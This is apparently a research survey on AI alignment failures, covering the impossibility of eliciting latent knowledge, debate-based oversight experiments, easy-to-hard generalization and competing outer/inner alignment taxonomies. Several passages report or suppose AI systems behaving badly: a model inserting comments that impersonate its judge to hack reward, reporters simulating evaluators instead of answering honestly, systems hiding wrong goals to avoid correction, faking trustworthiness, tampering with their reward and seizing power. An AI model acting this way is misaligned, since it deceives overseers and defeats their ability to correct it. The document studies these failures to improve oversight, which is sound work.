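*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a formal version of part of this argument. Its first example is an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check an answer about temperature against the measurements. They have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't check an answer about it directly. Sunshine is latent for them, although it influences what they do measure.

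The researchers draw such situations as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark the agent's decisions and its reward. In the weather diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements but not to the reward.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Rewarding correct answers is then a sensible way to encourage honesty, at least in the situations used for training.

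Under their definition of goal-environment ambiguity, a training environment is ambiguous between two reward functions, U and V, if exactly the same policies are best for both under every distribution of situations used in training. The best policies for U and V may still differ in situations outside training.

Suppose the evaluator can interpret only the temperature. The training data come from summer, when every warm day is sunny and every cool day is cloudy, so the evaluator is always right. Let U reward the answer most likely to be true and V reward agreement with the evaluator. U and V give every summer answer the same reward. In winter all days are cold and most are cloudy, so the evaluator always guesses "cloudy". If the agent can identify the sunny days from rainfall and wind, U rewards it for answering "sunny" on those days, while V rewards it for answering "cloudy".

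The theorem covers training that rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess. It assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but wrong somewhere else, and that the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. An agent is robustly capable in training if it behaves optimally under every training distribution. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

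An agent that is optimal for V in every season counts as robustly capable, because in summer the best policies for V are also the best for U. An indifferent method may output any robustly capable agent, including this one, and millions more summer reports would not exclude it. In winter, this agent answers "cloudy" on days when it believes the sun is shining.

Friedl and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion for cases where the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Random mistakes need not matter, because if the evaluator gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random, true answers still earn 0.9 on average and false ones earn 0.1. But if the evaluator is wrong on 60% of foggy mornings, false answers on those mornings earn 0.6 on average and true ones earn 0.4, so every agent that maximises the reward is dishonest. The reward is now misspecified, whereas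 in the summer example it was only underspecified. The proof of this second result requires extra conditions, such as the agent's answers affecting only its reward, which is rarely true of a chat assistant.

### What remains possible

The impossibility theorem depends mainly on the indifference assumption. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The theorem therefore rules out certainty without estimating how likely a dishonest agent is. Its conclusion would hold equally for a method that produced the simulator once in a million runs and for one that produced it every time.

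Real training methods favour some solutions over others. This bias might favour honesty, since an honest agent doesn't need a model of the evaluator. It might instead favour the simulator, if predicting a person's answer takes less computation than translating everything the system has learned into human terms. Developers would have to know which solution the bias favours before they could rely on it.

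The theorem also covers only feedback that depends on what the agent does. If developers could inspect the agent's internal calculations and tell whether it used the weather or a model of the evaluator, they could reward it directly for basing its answer on the weather. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this but don't offer a method.

They also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world using the same variables. An advanced system might have no internal variable that corresponds to sunshine, and then it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Dropping this assumption would probably make the problem harder.

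The ambiguity does no harm if the evaluator is right in every situation the agent will meet. Scalable oversight aims for this through methods that help people judge work they could not judge reliably unaided. The main alternative is easy-to-hard generalization, in which developers train a system on cases people can judge and rely on what it learns carrying over to harder ones.

### Debate as a source of better labels

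In debate, a leading method of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The opponent has a reason to point out the flaw in a wrong answer, so the judge doesn't need to find it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 human judgements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

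| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but guessing would have given 50%, so labels that are 57.6% accurate are still poor. If the remaining errors are predictable, a system trained on such labels would learn to reproduce them. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also asked people about a related subtopic after a debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the corrections carried over to the subtopic.

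*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identified conditions under which debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers.

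The other two pairings showed no benefit. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effects of these conditions from those of the models' general ability.

A judge that grades fixed answers well may do worse once a model is trained on its scores. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

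In the debate version, the model also played a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue too long.

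The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge further, letting the first player reply to the critic improved the results. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but they evaluated only models that had not trained for the debate.

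Both studies used tasks with answers that a program can check, so the researchers could measure the judge's errors. Many important judgements are less clear-cut. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts of a hard question may still need difficult judgement after it is divided, and that people may combine the answers wrongly. For instance, ten studies that rest on the same doubtful assumption are weaker evidence than ten independent ones, just as judges with correlated errors are worth fewer votes than the same number of independent judges.

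### Training on easy cases

Evidence on whether training carries over from easy to hard cases is mixed. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) summarises encouraging results from 2023 and 2024. Models trained on easy examples could nearly match models trained on hard ones, a reward model trained on easy examples could supervise training on hard ones, and labels from a weak model could bring out the greater abilities of a stronger model.

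Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the recorded answers of thousands of language models. In their formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability sigmoid(θ − β). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the question as the model's opponent. They sorted each dataset's questions into ten difficulty levels and trained seven models on one level at a time.

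The models improved most on difficulty levels close to the one they had trained on. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models became less accurate than before training. When the largest model trained on the easiest questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it did well on neighbouring levels, but its performance soon deteriorated on the harder half.

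The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easier versions of a task, such as three-step plans, improved performance on harder versions, such as five-step plans, with every method tested except ordinary fine-tuning. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the gains were close to zero or negative.

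*POPE* (2026) reports a negative result for reinforcement learning. Adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up early progress on the hard problems, but the model eventually solved fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone. Training on the hard problems was difficult because the model rarely found a correct solution to reinforce, so the experiment is weak evidence about cases in which the system knows the answer and people can't check it.

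The same caution applies to most of this evidence, because a question can be hard for a model to answer, for a person to answer, or for a person to check. Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings of difficulty were mostly poor predictors of difficulty for models, so some cases that people can't label may be easy for the system. That would make generalization more promising than their main results suggest. But the experiments measured only whether models found correct answers. To distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator, researchers would need questions on which the evaluators are confidently wrong and someone else knows the truth.

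### When one method can replace the other

Better oversight can make generalization less important when people can check every consequential output. If a debate reliably exposes bad plans for the vault, the operators can reject them, even if the system's own reports are sometimes dishonest. Checking by debate becomes impractical when a system produces thousands of outputs an hour and each debate takes a person several minutes.

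Generalization can work without debate when the truth becomes observable later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from the position they had calculated. Developers could similarly install sunshine recorders at a few weather stations and check whether an agent trained on other questions had reported sunshine honestly.

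Many uses of AI need both methods, because checking takes a lot of work and no later measurement will show whether the answer was right. Developers could train on easy cases and use debate to check a random sample of hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than training directly on the oversight method's results. If a check of 300 random outputs finds no errors, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of outputs contain an error that the check would detect. When the stakes are low, they can run these checks after deployment and retrain if they find a problem, but when the stakes are high, they need the results before deployment, on cases that resemble the ones the system will handle.

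Such a check can't find tampering that fools both the evaluators and their assistants. Developers would then need evidence from inside the system or a theory that predicts how it will generalize. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a framework for such a theory. It treats each requirement developers can test as a sample from a larger family, and the goal is to determine how many a learner must see before it also meets the others. Any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the tested requirements relate to the untested ones. If people can test only the easy requirements, more tests of the same kind won't reveal whether those assumptions hold for the hard ones.

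## The competing classifications, tested on the same cases

A reporter that predicts what its evaluators believe can count as a failure of oversight, because better-informed evaluators would have caught its false answers. It can also count as a failure of generalization, because every training label may have been correct. Researchers have proposed many schemes for classifying such failures, and these schemes often put the same case in opposite categories.

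### Outer and inner alignment

The best-known scheme dates from 2019, when Evan Hubinger and his co-authors studied whether a trained network might run its own search for good actions. Such a network could have an objective that differs from the one its designers trained it on. The scheme therefore separates outer alignment, which means matching the training objective to the designers' intentions, from inner alignment, which means matching the network's own objective to the training objective.

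Hubinger has since changed the definitions of outer and inner alignment. In 2021 he presented them as two tasks for someone planning a training run. Outer alignment meant finding a reward function that a model could optimize with good results, and inner alignment meant explaining why training would produce a model that optimizes it. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. It describes inner alignment as the problem of making models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check.

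The new definitions move some failures from one category to the other. Some models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit their rewards in training. Hubinger classifies these cases under inner alignment, but by the 2019 definition, a reward that reinforces exploits is an outer alignment failure.

Paul Christiano uses "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" mostly to describe a two-step plan. Designers first develop an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that pursues only that objective. He doesn't think anyone can, in general, examine a finished system and divide it into an outer part and an inner part. Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* (2022) quotes an interview in which Christiano explains the terms.

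### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization describe failures rather than plans. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) uses them to turn the outer-inner distinction into a test of behaviour, the same test that separated the CoinRun failures earlier. If a policy acts competently but badly in a new environment, the failure is outer if the behaviour scores high on the original reward function and inner if it scores low. Ngo calls this Framing 1 and recommends it for connecting alignment to mainstream machine learning.

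The test needs a reward function with a clear value in the new environment. Ngo worries most about systems that move to very different environments, where even human evaluators could reasonably extend the original reward in several ways. Framing 1.5 therefore classifies failures by their main cause. Failures caused mainly by incorrect training rewards are outer, and those caused mainly by the learner's inductive bias are inner. A failure caused by a wrong label for the covered camera is clearly outer, since correcting that one label would prevent it.

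Framing 2 defines a goal as a policy's internal representation of some feature of outcomes that closely tracks how good the policy estimates those outcomes to be. Suppose an agent rates outcomes with more money higher, but only because money buys coffee. Among outcomes with the same amount of coffee, money makes no difference to its estimates, so coffee is a final goal and money is only an instrumental one. A policy is misaligned if its final goals match human preferences poorly, and the misalignment is outer to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. Ngo mainly uses this framing because it suits future systems that are more goal-directed than present ones.

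Framing 3 covers systems that keep learning after deployment. If better feedback could have changed the system's goals quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe, the failure is outer. If the goals barely respond to thousands of corrections, the cause is something else, perhaps earlier training. Ngo treats this as a spectrum that needs no sharp line between goals that change after 10 training steps and goals that take 100,000.

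Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind proposed a related scheme to map the field of alignment research. She compares the ideal specification (what the designers wish for), the design specification (the objective they implement) and the revealed specification (the objective the system's behaviour suggests). Outer alignment closes the gap between the ideal and design specifications, and inner alignment closes the one between the design and revealed specifications.

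In Krakovna's account, underspecification causes goal misgeneralization. The system observes the design specification only on its training data, where several goals fit, so it can learn the wrong goal even if the specification is correct everywhere. But underspecification can also cause an outer failure earlier, when the reward model is learned. Several reward models can fit people's comparisons, and if the wrong one is learned, the design specification is wrong too.

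The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) keeps the two-way split between a wrong reward and a wrong goal. The report aims to help policymakers, for whom knowing that a correct reward can still produce a wrong goal probably matters more than knowing how to sort borderline cases.

A newer taxonomy from the LessWrong forum divides inner misalignment into five kinds:

- **Perfect-correlate:** the system learns something that always accompanied the objective in training, such as the output of a particular reward file instead of the rule that the file implements.
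- **Overfit:** the system's goals fail to carry over to new situations for ordinary reasons, which more training examples or a smaller model should fix.
- **Underfit:** the system departs from the objective even in training situations.
- **Gradient:** the updates that training makes push the system towards something other than the objective.
- **Precocious:** partway through training, the system acquires a wrong goal and hides it to avoid correction.

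The classification also includes two kinds of outer misalignment. In one, rewards for capability overpower the training meant to align the system. In the other, graders fail to reward what the developers intended. The author says several kinds can occur together.

Perfect-correlate misalignment is the closest match to underspecification. The border between outer and inner misalignment was hard to draw here as well. A commenter argued that gradient misalignment is a kind of outer misalignment, and the author replied that one could describe any failure to generalize as a failure to specify the right training. If so, the border depends on how much of the training process we expect designers to specify.

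### Sorting by the part that failed

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by stage into problems with human feedback, the reward model and the policy. A further group covers problems with training the reward model and the policy together. They call a problem fundamental if developers can overcome it only with a method that is no longer RLHF, and tractable otherwise. They draw this distinction because developers need to know which problems to address by improving RLHF and which to address with other safety measures.

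Underspecification appears twice in this scheme, as a tractable problem when a reward model misgeneralizes from correct labels and as a fundamental one when a policy misgeneralizes from correct rewards. It is hard to see why the two should differ, since in both cases a network learns one of several functions that fit correct data. Casper and colleagues call the policy's problem fundamental because deployment can always differ from training, but that is equally true for a reward model. They do describe the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft.

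Other schemes sort the wrong rewards themselves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately wrong rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic control and insulin dosing. They wanted to know when more capable agents would exploit such rewards, and they grouped the rewards into three kinds to help interpret the results:

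- **Misweighting:** the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance, for example by penalizing a car's acceleration too little.
- **Ontological:** the reward captures the same concept through a different quantity, such as average speed instead of average commuting time.
- **Scope:** the reward measures the right quantity in too small an area, such as traffic on highways but not on local streets.

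In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, the ontological error led larger networks to stop the car they controlled on the ramp, so that the cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. Suppose ten cars could all travel at 25 metres per second if one of them merged. If that car stops instead, the other nine can travel at 30, and the average speed of all ten rises to 27 even though one driver never arrives.

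Five of the nine rewards led to policies that did badly on the true reward: one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological ones, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine rewards are too few to show that one kind is more dangerous than another.

The covered camera also shows that the three kinds can overlap. A reward that gives the clean room a weight of 0 and the clean picture a weight of 1 misweights two considerations. We could equally say that it measures cleanliness through the wrong quantity, or that it measures dirt only where the camera can see it. Pan and colleagues compare a written reward with a known true one, so the label depends on how the two rewards are written. The scheme doesn't apply to the coin case, because the reward was correct.

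*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) looks for faults in the reward function, the training environment and the learning algorithm, and allows all three to be at fault in the same case. Its example is a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiding team learned to throw away a ramp that the seekers needed. People usually call this a misspecified reward, because the hiders' reward went up. But the hiders could only do it because of a bug in the game's physics, so fixing the environment would also have prevented it.

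### Five cases, different labels

Even specialists find these categories hard to apply consistently. In Rohin Shah's *Pop quiz* (2023), an AI system writes changes to a computer program, and during training programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful. After deployment, the system forces people to spend their days approving useless changes. Shah described this scenario to more than ten alignment researchers, and most called it outer misalignment.

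A second version adds that the system had been planning this all along and wrote useful changes only to win trust. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. But this version only adds detail to the first, so the first can't be clearly outer if the second is clearly inner. Shah suspects that people call a story outer when it describes the training and inner when it describes the system's thinking, though most failures involve both.

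The table applies four schemes to five cases discussed earlier. We assume that the labels or rewards people supplied in training were correct in each case.

| Case | Framing 1 of Ngo | 2025 definitions of Hubinger | Stage in Casper and colleagues | Changes that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot covers its camera, which no training example showed | Outer if the learned reward gives the score, inner if a correct labeller does | Inner | Reward model | Labelled examples of covered cameras; different starting weights |
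| Agent runs past the coin | Inner | Inner | Policy | Coins in other places; a different inductive bias |
| Two reward models fit the same comparisons but prefer different responses | Outer, once a policy exploits one of them | Inner | Reward model | More comparisons; different pretraining |
| Reporter predicts evaluators' beliefs | Outer if the evaluators give the score, inner if the truth does | Both | Human feedback or policy | Evaluators who know more; a different inductive bias |
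| System seeks its grader's approval | Outer if the grader approves of the bad behaviour, inner if not | Inner | Policy | Fewer exploitable rewards; a different inductive bias |

Only the coin gets a simple answer under every scheme. Each of the others changes its label with some further assumption.

*Pop quiz* discusses another scheme that seems to avoid this. Under this scheme, a failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system generalized badly. The classification then depends on what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs, all five cases are inner. If it means rewarding them only when the system produced them for the right reasons, all five are outer, including the coin case, because the agent was rewarded while heading for the wall.

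Both definitions are useful. The one based on outputs describes what most graders can do now, and the one based on reasons explains how research on eliciting latent knowledge can count as work on outer alignment. That research aims to produce feedback that takes account of what the system knows.

### What the reward would have been

The coin is an easy case because a program supplied the reward, so anyone can calculate the reward for running past the coin. When people supply the reward, someone has to decide what those people would have said about a situation they never judged.

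Suppose no training example included a covered camera. If one had, a labeller standing in the room would have marked a dirty room as 0, while a labeller who saw only the image would have marked it as 1. The two labellers agree on the clear-camera examples, so the robot's training and later behaviour are the same with either one. Yet we would call its failure inner if we imagine the labeller in the room, and outer if we imagine the one who saw only the image. The same problem arises for the system in the quiz, whose reward could be either how useful a programmer judges a change to be or the chance that a programmer approves it.

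A commenter on *Pop quiz* argues that such hypothetical rewards shouldn't determine how the failure is classified, because a reward that nobody gave can't have influenced the trained system. The commenter is right about the cause of the failure, since changing a reward function only for inputs that never occur in training doesn't change the trained system.

But the hypothetical label is still a good guide to whether more labels will help, even if it is a poor guide to what went wrong. If the designers now collect examples of covered cameras, a labeller in the room will correct the robot, while a labeller who sees only the camera image will reinforce the mistake.

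*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* traces the difficulty to systems with a narrow task. Its example is a question-answering system that kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions. A reward for correct answers seems right for the task, which suggests that the system generalized badly. But adding a penalty for kidnapping would have prevented the failure, which suggests that the original reward was wrong. The post recommends deciding in advance what the reward function has to cover and what the training process has to teach. This division is a convention, but it makes the labels consistent.

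One reply to the post distinguishes inner misalignment as a threat, meaning that a system may pursue a bad objective whatever its rewards, from inner alignment as a required part of a particular safety plan. Developers can address the threat without achieving inner alignment, for example by restricting a system so that it can't do serious harm even if it is misaligned.

### The reward model as objective and as learner

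Schemes also disagree because RLHF trains two networks, first a reward model and then a policy. The assistants that learned to overuse lists are an example. If we treat the reward model as the objective, the policy did what it was trained to do and the objective was wrong. But the reward model itself misgeneralized if the objective is people's judgments, since its training data didn't justify favouring lists.

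Both descriptions of the error are accurate. The reward model's failure to generalize became the policy's misspecified reward, so anyone using a scheme with only two categories has to specify which network they are describing. Casper and colleagues' scheme works better here because it identifies the stage where the error arose, so developers can also see that retraining the policy on the same reward model won't help.

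The reporter in the vault can have the same double role. On its own, it is a learner that may generalize wrongly from easy questions. If developers use its answers to decide which plans to reward, its mistakes become errors in the feedback for the system that makes the plans. This is why Krakovna discusses eliciting latent knowledge under outer alignment but also lists it as a possible remedy for deceptive models, which she places under inner alignment.

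### One failure with several causes

A single label also hides that several changes could have prevented the same failure. The CoinRun agent would have done better if a few training levels had placed the coin away from the wall, and it might also have done better with an inductive bias towards noticing coins. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* suggests a third change, a higher reward for reaching the coin quickly. That would probably not have helped, because the coin was next to the wall in every training level, so an agent running right would have earned the same bonus as one seeking the coin.

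Framing 1.5 asks for the main cause, which works only when one cause clearly dominates. Suppose the cleaning robot covers its camera only if both its data lack covered cameras and its starting weights favour the picture. Changing either one would prevent the failure entirely, so comparing how much of the failure each change prevents doesn't show which cause contributed more. Shah considers this framing an improvement for informal thinking but notes that there is often no single root cause.

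The main cause can also change with technology. Today's rewards usually depend only on what a system does. If developers learned to reward a network for its internal activity too, they could prevent more failures by changing the reward. Those failures would then count as outer under Framing 1.5. Ngo regards this as an advantage, because turning an obscure inner failure into a visible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

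Reward-seeking adds a case that fits neither category. A system might take over the computer that calculates its reward and set the reward to its maximum. This behaviour scores high under the altered reward function but low under the original. Ngo puts such tampering in a category of its own, but expects it to result from misaligned goals more often than it causes them.

A commenter on the root-cause post points out that a list of causes doesn't divide the problem of AI safety into parts that would add up to a solution, which the outer-inner scheme at least attempts. Shah takes a similar position in *Pop quiz*, which advises against using the outer-inner distinction to sort arbitrary failures but accepts it as a way to organize a plan. In such a plan, developers would define good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then search for new situations in which the system would still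 act badly. Even there, Shah would avoid the words "outer" and "inner" and instead describe the quality of the feedback, the range of the data and the facts that the system knows but its overseers don't.

### Does "misgeneralization" merge two problems?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the term "goal misgeneralization" covers two problems with different solutions. An AI that makes people happy throughout its training may be pursuing happiness, but with a concept of happiness that includes keeping people drugged in cells. Or it may have no goal that resembles happiness, only a mixture of other drives that happened to produce kind behaviour in training. Designers have to correct the concept in the first case, and make the system care about a single concept at all in the second.

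Two cleaning robots illustrate the difference. The first robot's goal is a clean camera image. The second's only goal is to charge its battery, and in training the charger unlocks when the floor is clean. Both clean the room every day. If someone leaves the charger unlocked, the first robot keeps cleaning and the second stops. The second robot never had a concept of cleanliness to extend wrongly, so Soares would call "misgeneralization" an especially poor word for its failure.

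Soares fears that merging the two makes both easier to dismiss. People may assume that a more intelligent system will understand what we mean by happiness. He agrees that it probably will, but a system can understand a concept without pursuing it.

The best reply is that the term is meant to describe behaviour. Developers can apply Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition without knowing what the network represents. The two robots also share an underlying problem, because the training data in both cases fit several explanations of good behaviour. The first remedy is the same too, since rooms with an unlocked charger would expose the second robot's problem just as covered cameras would expose the first's.

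The reply justifies having a common name, but Soares is right that developers can't tell from the name what to expect next. CoinRun suggests the difference already matters in small systems. The agent's two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so its designers had no single wrong concept to correct. Framing 2 of *Outer vs inner misalignment* can describe this difference, because it defines goals by internal representations and treats a policy without goals as neither aligned nor misaligned. But applying it requires a reliable way to read those representations.

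### Turner's objection to dividing alignment in two

Turner rejects the outer-inner split as a plan, arguing that it makes alignment harder than it needs to be. The plan is to write an objective that captures what people want, train a system on it, and make the system care about nothing else.

A system that cares only about a grader's score has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates. The number of possible plans is enormous, and Turner is 95% confident that any such objective for real-world tasks will give high scores to some plans unrelated to what its designers wanted. The designers would need a grader that even a much more intelligent system couldn't fool. Turner would rather produce a system that cares about diamonds, for example, than one that cares about a high estimate of how many diamonds it will make.

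The objection also holds that a reward can help produce good goals without describing them. Turner compares a reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like one. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, though lifted paws are not the aim.

Turner's main evidence comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to stimulate his brain's reward system. Human values therefore seem to have developed without inner alignment to the system that shaped them. Turner counts this as about one bit of evidence against the outer-inner approach, enough to roughly double the odds against it.

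On this view, an underspecified reward is not a failure in itself. Suppose a person watches an AI through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin at the end of a maze. The same rewards would fit the goal of reaching any metal disc. Turner argues that if the AI nevertheless comes to care about gold coins, the ambiguity did no harm. Hubinger's reply, in a dialogue he accepted as a fair account of his views, is that designers would in practice need more rewards to rule out silver coins. The outcome then depends on which goal training tends to select, and Turner doubts that researchers will have a precise theory of this in time.

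One reader of the essay accepts the comparison with a chisel but draws the opposite conclusion, that alignment should be harder because designers have less control over the result if rewards shape goals only indirectly. Others reply that the plan is less demanding than Turner suggests. A commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* argues that the reward has to withstand only the abilities of the AI it trains, which may not exceed human ones. Christiano similarly told Turner that the reward can differ from what people want as long as the system can't predict where the two differ in the situations it can reach.

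The strongest reply to Turner's argument is that developers already use systems, such as best-of-n selection, in which an error in the reward model does damage whatever goals the language model has. The argument may be a good reason to avoid such designs, but anyone who uses them needs a reward that stays accurate when outputs are selected for scoring highly on it. Training may also unintentionally produce some concern for the grader, as the o3 checkpoints suggest.

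## How the classifications shape research agendas

Calling a failure outer or inner doesn't change the failure, but it can change which projects researchers propose and which results they accept as progress. In one early agenda, a classification also affected who could get money. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Measuring and forecasting risks*, invited proposals for funding, in a document whose newest references date from 2021. It asks for measurements of three risks that could worsen as models become more capable:

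- **Objective hacking:** a system earns reward in a way nobody intended.
- **Competent misgeneralization:** a system's skills carry over to new situations better than its values do.
- **Intent misalignment:** a system could do what the user wants but doesn't.

Anyone proposing work on any other failure had to argue that it comes from inadequate feedback or competent misgeneralization, or is otherwise connected to alignment.

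Reward models already fell into more than one of these categories. Steinhardt mentions their misgeneralization under objective hacking but discusses it under robustness. The request separates the question of how fast the quantity of human data must grow as tasks become more complex from the question of how good the supervisors must be. These correspond roughly to missing labels and wrong labels. A system trained by rushed crowd workers might produce bad outputs that a careful person would easily catch, and Steinhardt asks whether a slightly more attentive supervisor could steer a much more powerful model.

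This agenda counts only reproducible quantities as measurements, which excludes single anecdotes and theorems. A careful study that looks for deception and finds none also counts. Progress starts with finding any example of a failure and ends with a formula for how the failure scales with model size or data.

### Proving what data can determine

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse, a co-author of the results on partial identifiability, sets out a research agenda that mainly produces theorems. Skalse argues that nobody has a reliable way to specify what an AI system should do, and equates this problem with outer alignment. Skalse expects rewards to matter even if other training methods dominate for a while, because those methods can't take a system far beyond what people already know how to do. A chess program can become strong by imitating strong players, but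 it needs something like a reward to invent new strategies.

Each project in the agenda builds on the one before it. Researchers first choose a language for goals, such as ordinary reward functions or temporal logic, and then need a measure of how far apart two goals are. Skalse and Abate, for example, used a distance that depends on how two rewards rank policies.

With a measure of distance between rewards, researchers can ask how much a system loses by optimizing a reward at a given distance from the intended one. They can then ask whether a learning method ever gets close enough, how much data it needs, and how badly a wrong assumption about people would distort the result. Even if they can limit the remaining error, they still have to work out how a system should optimize an imperfect reward safely.

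Success here means a guarantee, such as a limit on regret, with explicit assumptions. Skalse doesn't think purely empirical methods can provide enough assurance for very powerful systems. The agenda can also succeed by ruling a method out. Skalse writes that researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning if slight errors in a model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The theorems about misjudged discounts give some support to that conclusion, though they describe worst cases.

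Skalse estimates that a mathematical theory of outer alignment could take one to three years if more people worked on it. Such a theory would not help with inner alignment, which Skalse accepts may be the bigger problem.

### Pairing remedies with failures

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI. It divides misalignment into specification gaming, caused by flawed rewards or training data, and goal misgeneralization, caused by underspecified ones.

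The main remedy for flawed specifications is amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight. It is meant to produce feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. The main remedy for behaviour outside the training distribution is robust training, which involves searching for inputs on which the system might behave badly and training it on them.

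In practice, the remedies depend on each other. Robust training needs so many judgments that a cheaper AI judge has to supply most of them, and that judge can misgeneralize too. Shah and colleagues therefore want judges that detect their own uncertainty and pass uncertain cases to stronger oversight.

They also discuss a remedy for specification gaming that works even if nobody detects the gaming. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. If its reward depends on the final result, it can learn to write weak tests. Developers can instead train the two steps separately and reward the tests based on whether an overseer finds them useful. The overseer will give weak tests a low score because they look unhelpful, without having to notice that they make cheating easier.

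Within oversight, DeepMind plans to concentrate on debate. The alternative is to accept weak human feedback and change the training so that a system generalizes well from it. Shah and colleagues prefer debate because they are more hopeful about improving feedback than about controlling generalization well enough to rely on it, a judgment that doesn't follow from the classification.

Research on debate makes progress when judges become more accurate in experiments where the debaters know more or reason better than the judge. Progress on a whole safety plan means that a well-equipped red team, a group assigned to break the plan, looks for counterexamples to its assumptions and finds none. Shah and colleagues note that such tests are better at exposing a bad plan than at showing that a plan is sound.

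### Inputs nobody can test and tasks nobody can grade

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith starts from a division between safe and dangerous inputs. A dangerous input gives a system an option that might let it permanently disempower humanity. Developers can't watch it take that option and then retrain it, so it has to behave well the first time. A talk that Carlsmith (2025) gave in September of that year sets out four steps:

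- Get the system to follow instructions on the safe inputs that developers can test.
- Make sure it isn't faking this behaviour to mislead them about what it will do on dangerous inputs.
- Learn enough about generalization to rule out other reasons why it might stop following instructions there.
- Give it instructions that forbid seizing power.

The two middle steps of Carlsmith's approach address underspecification. A system that behaves well on safe inputs might always follow instructions, or it might stop once it can take control. Carlsmith distinguishes systems that deliberately hide that they would stop from systems whose motives simply lead them to behave differently in new circumstances.

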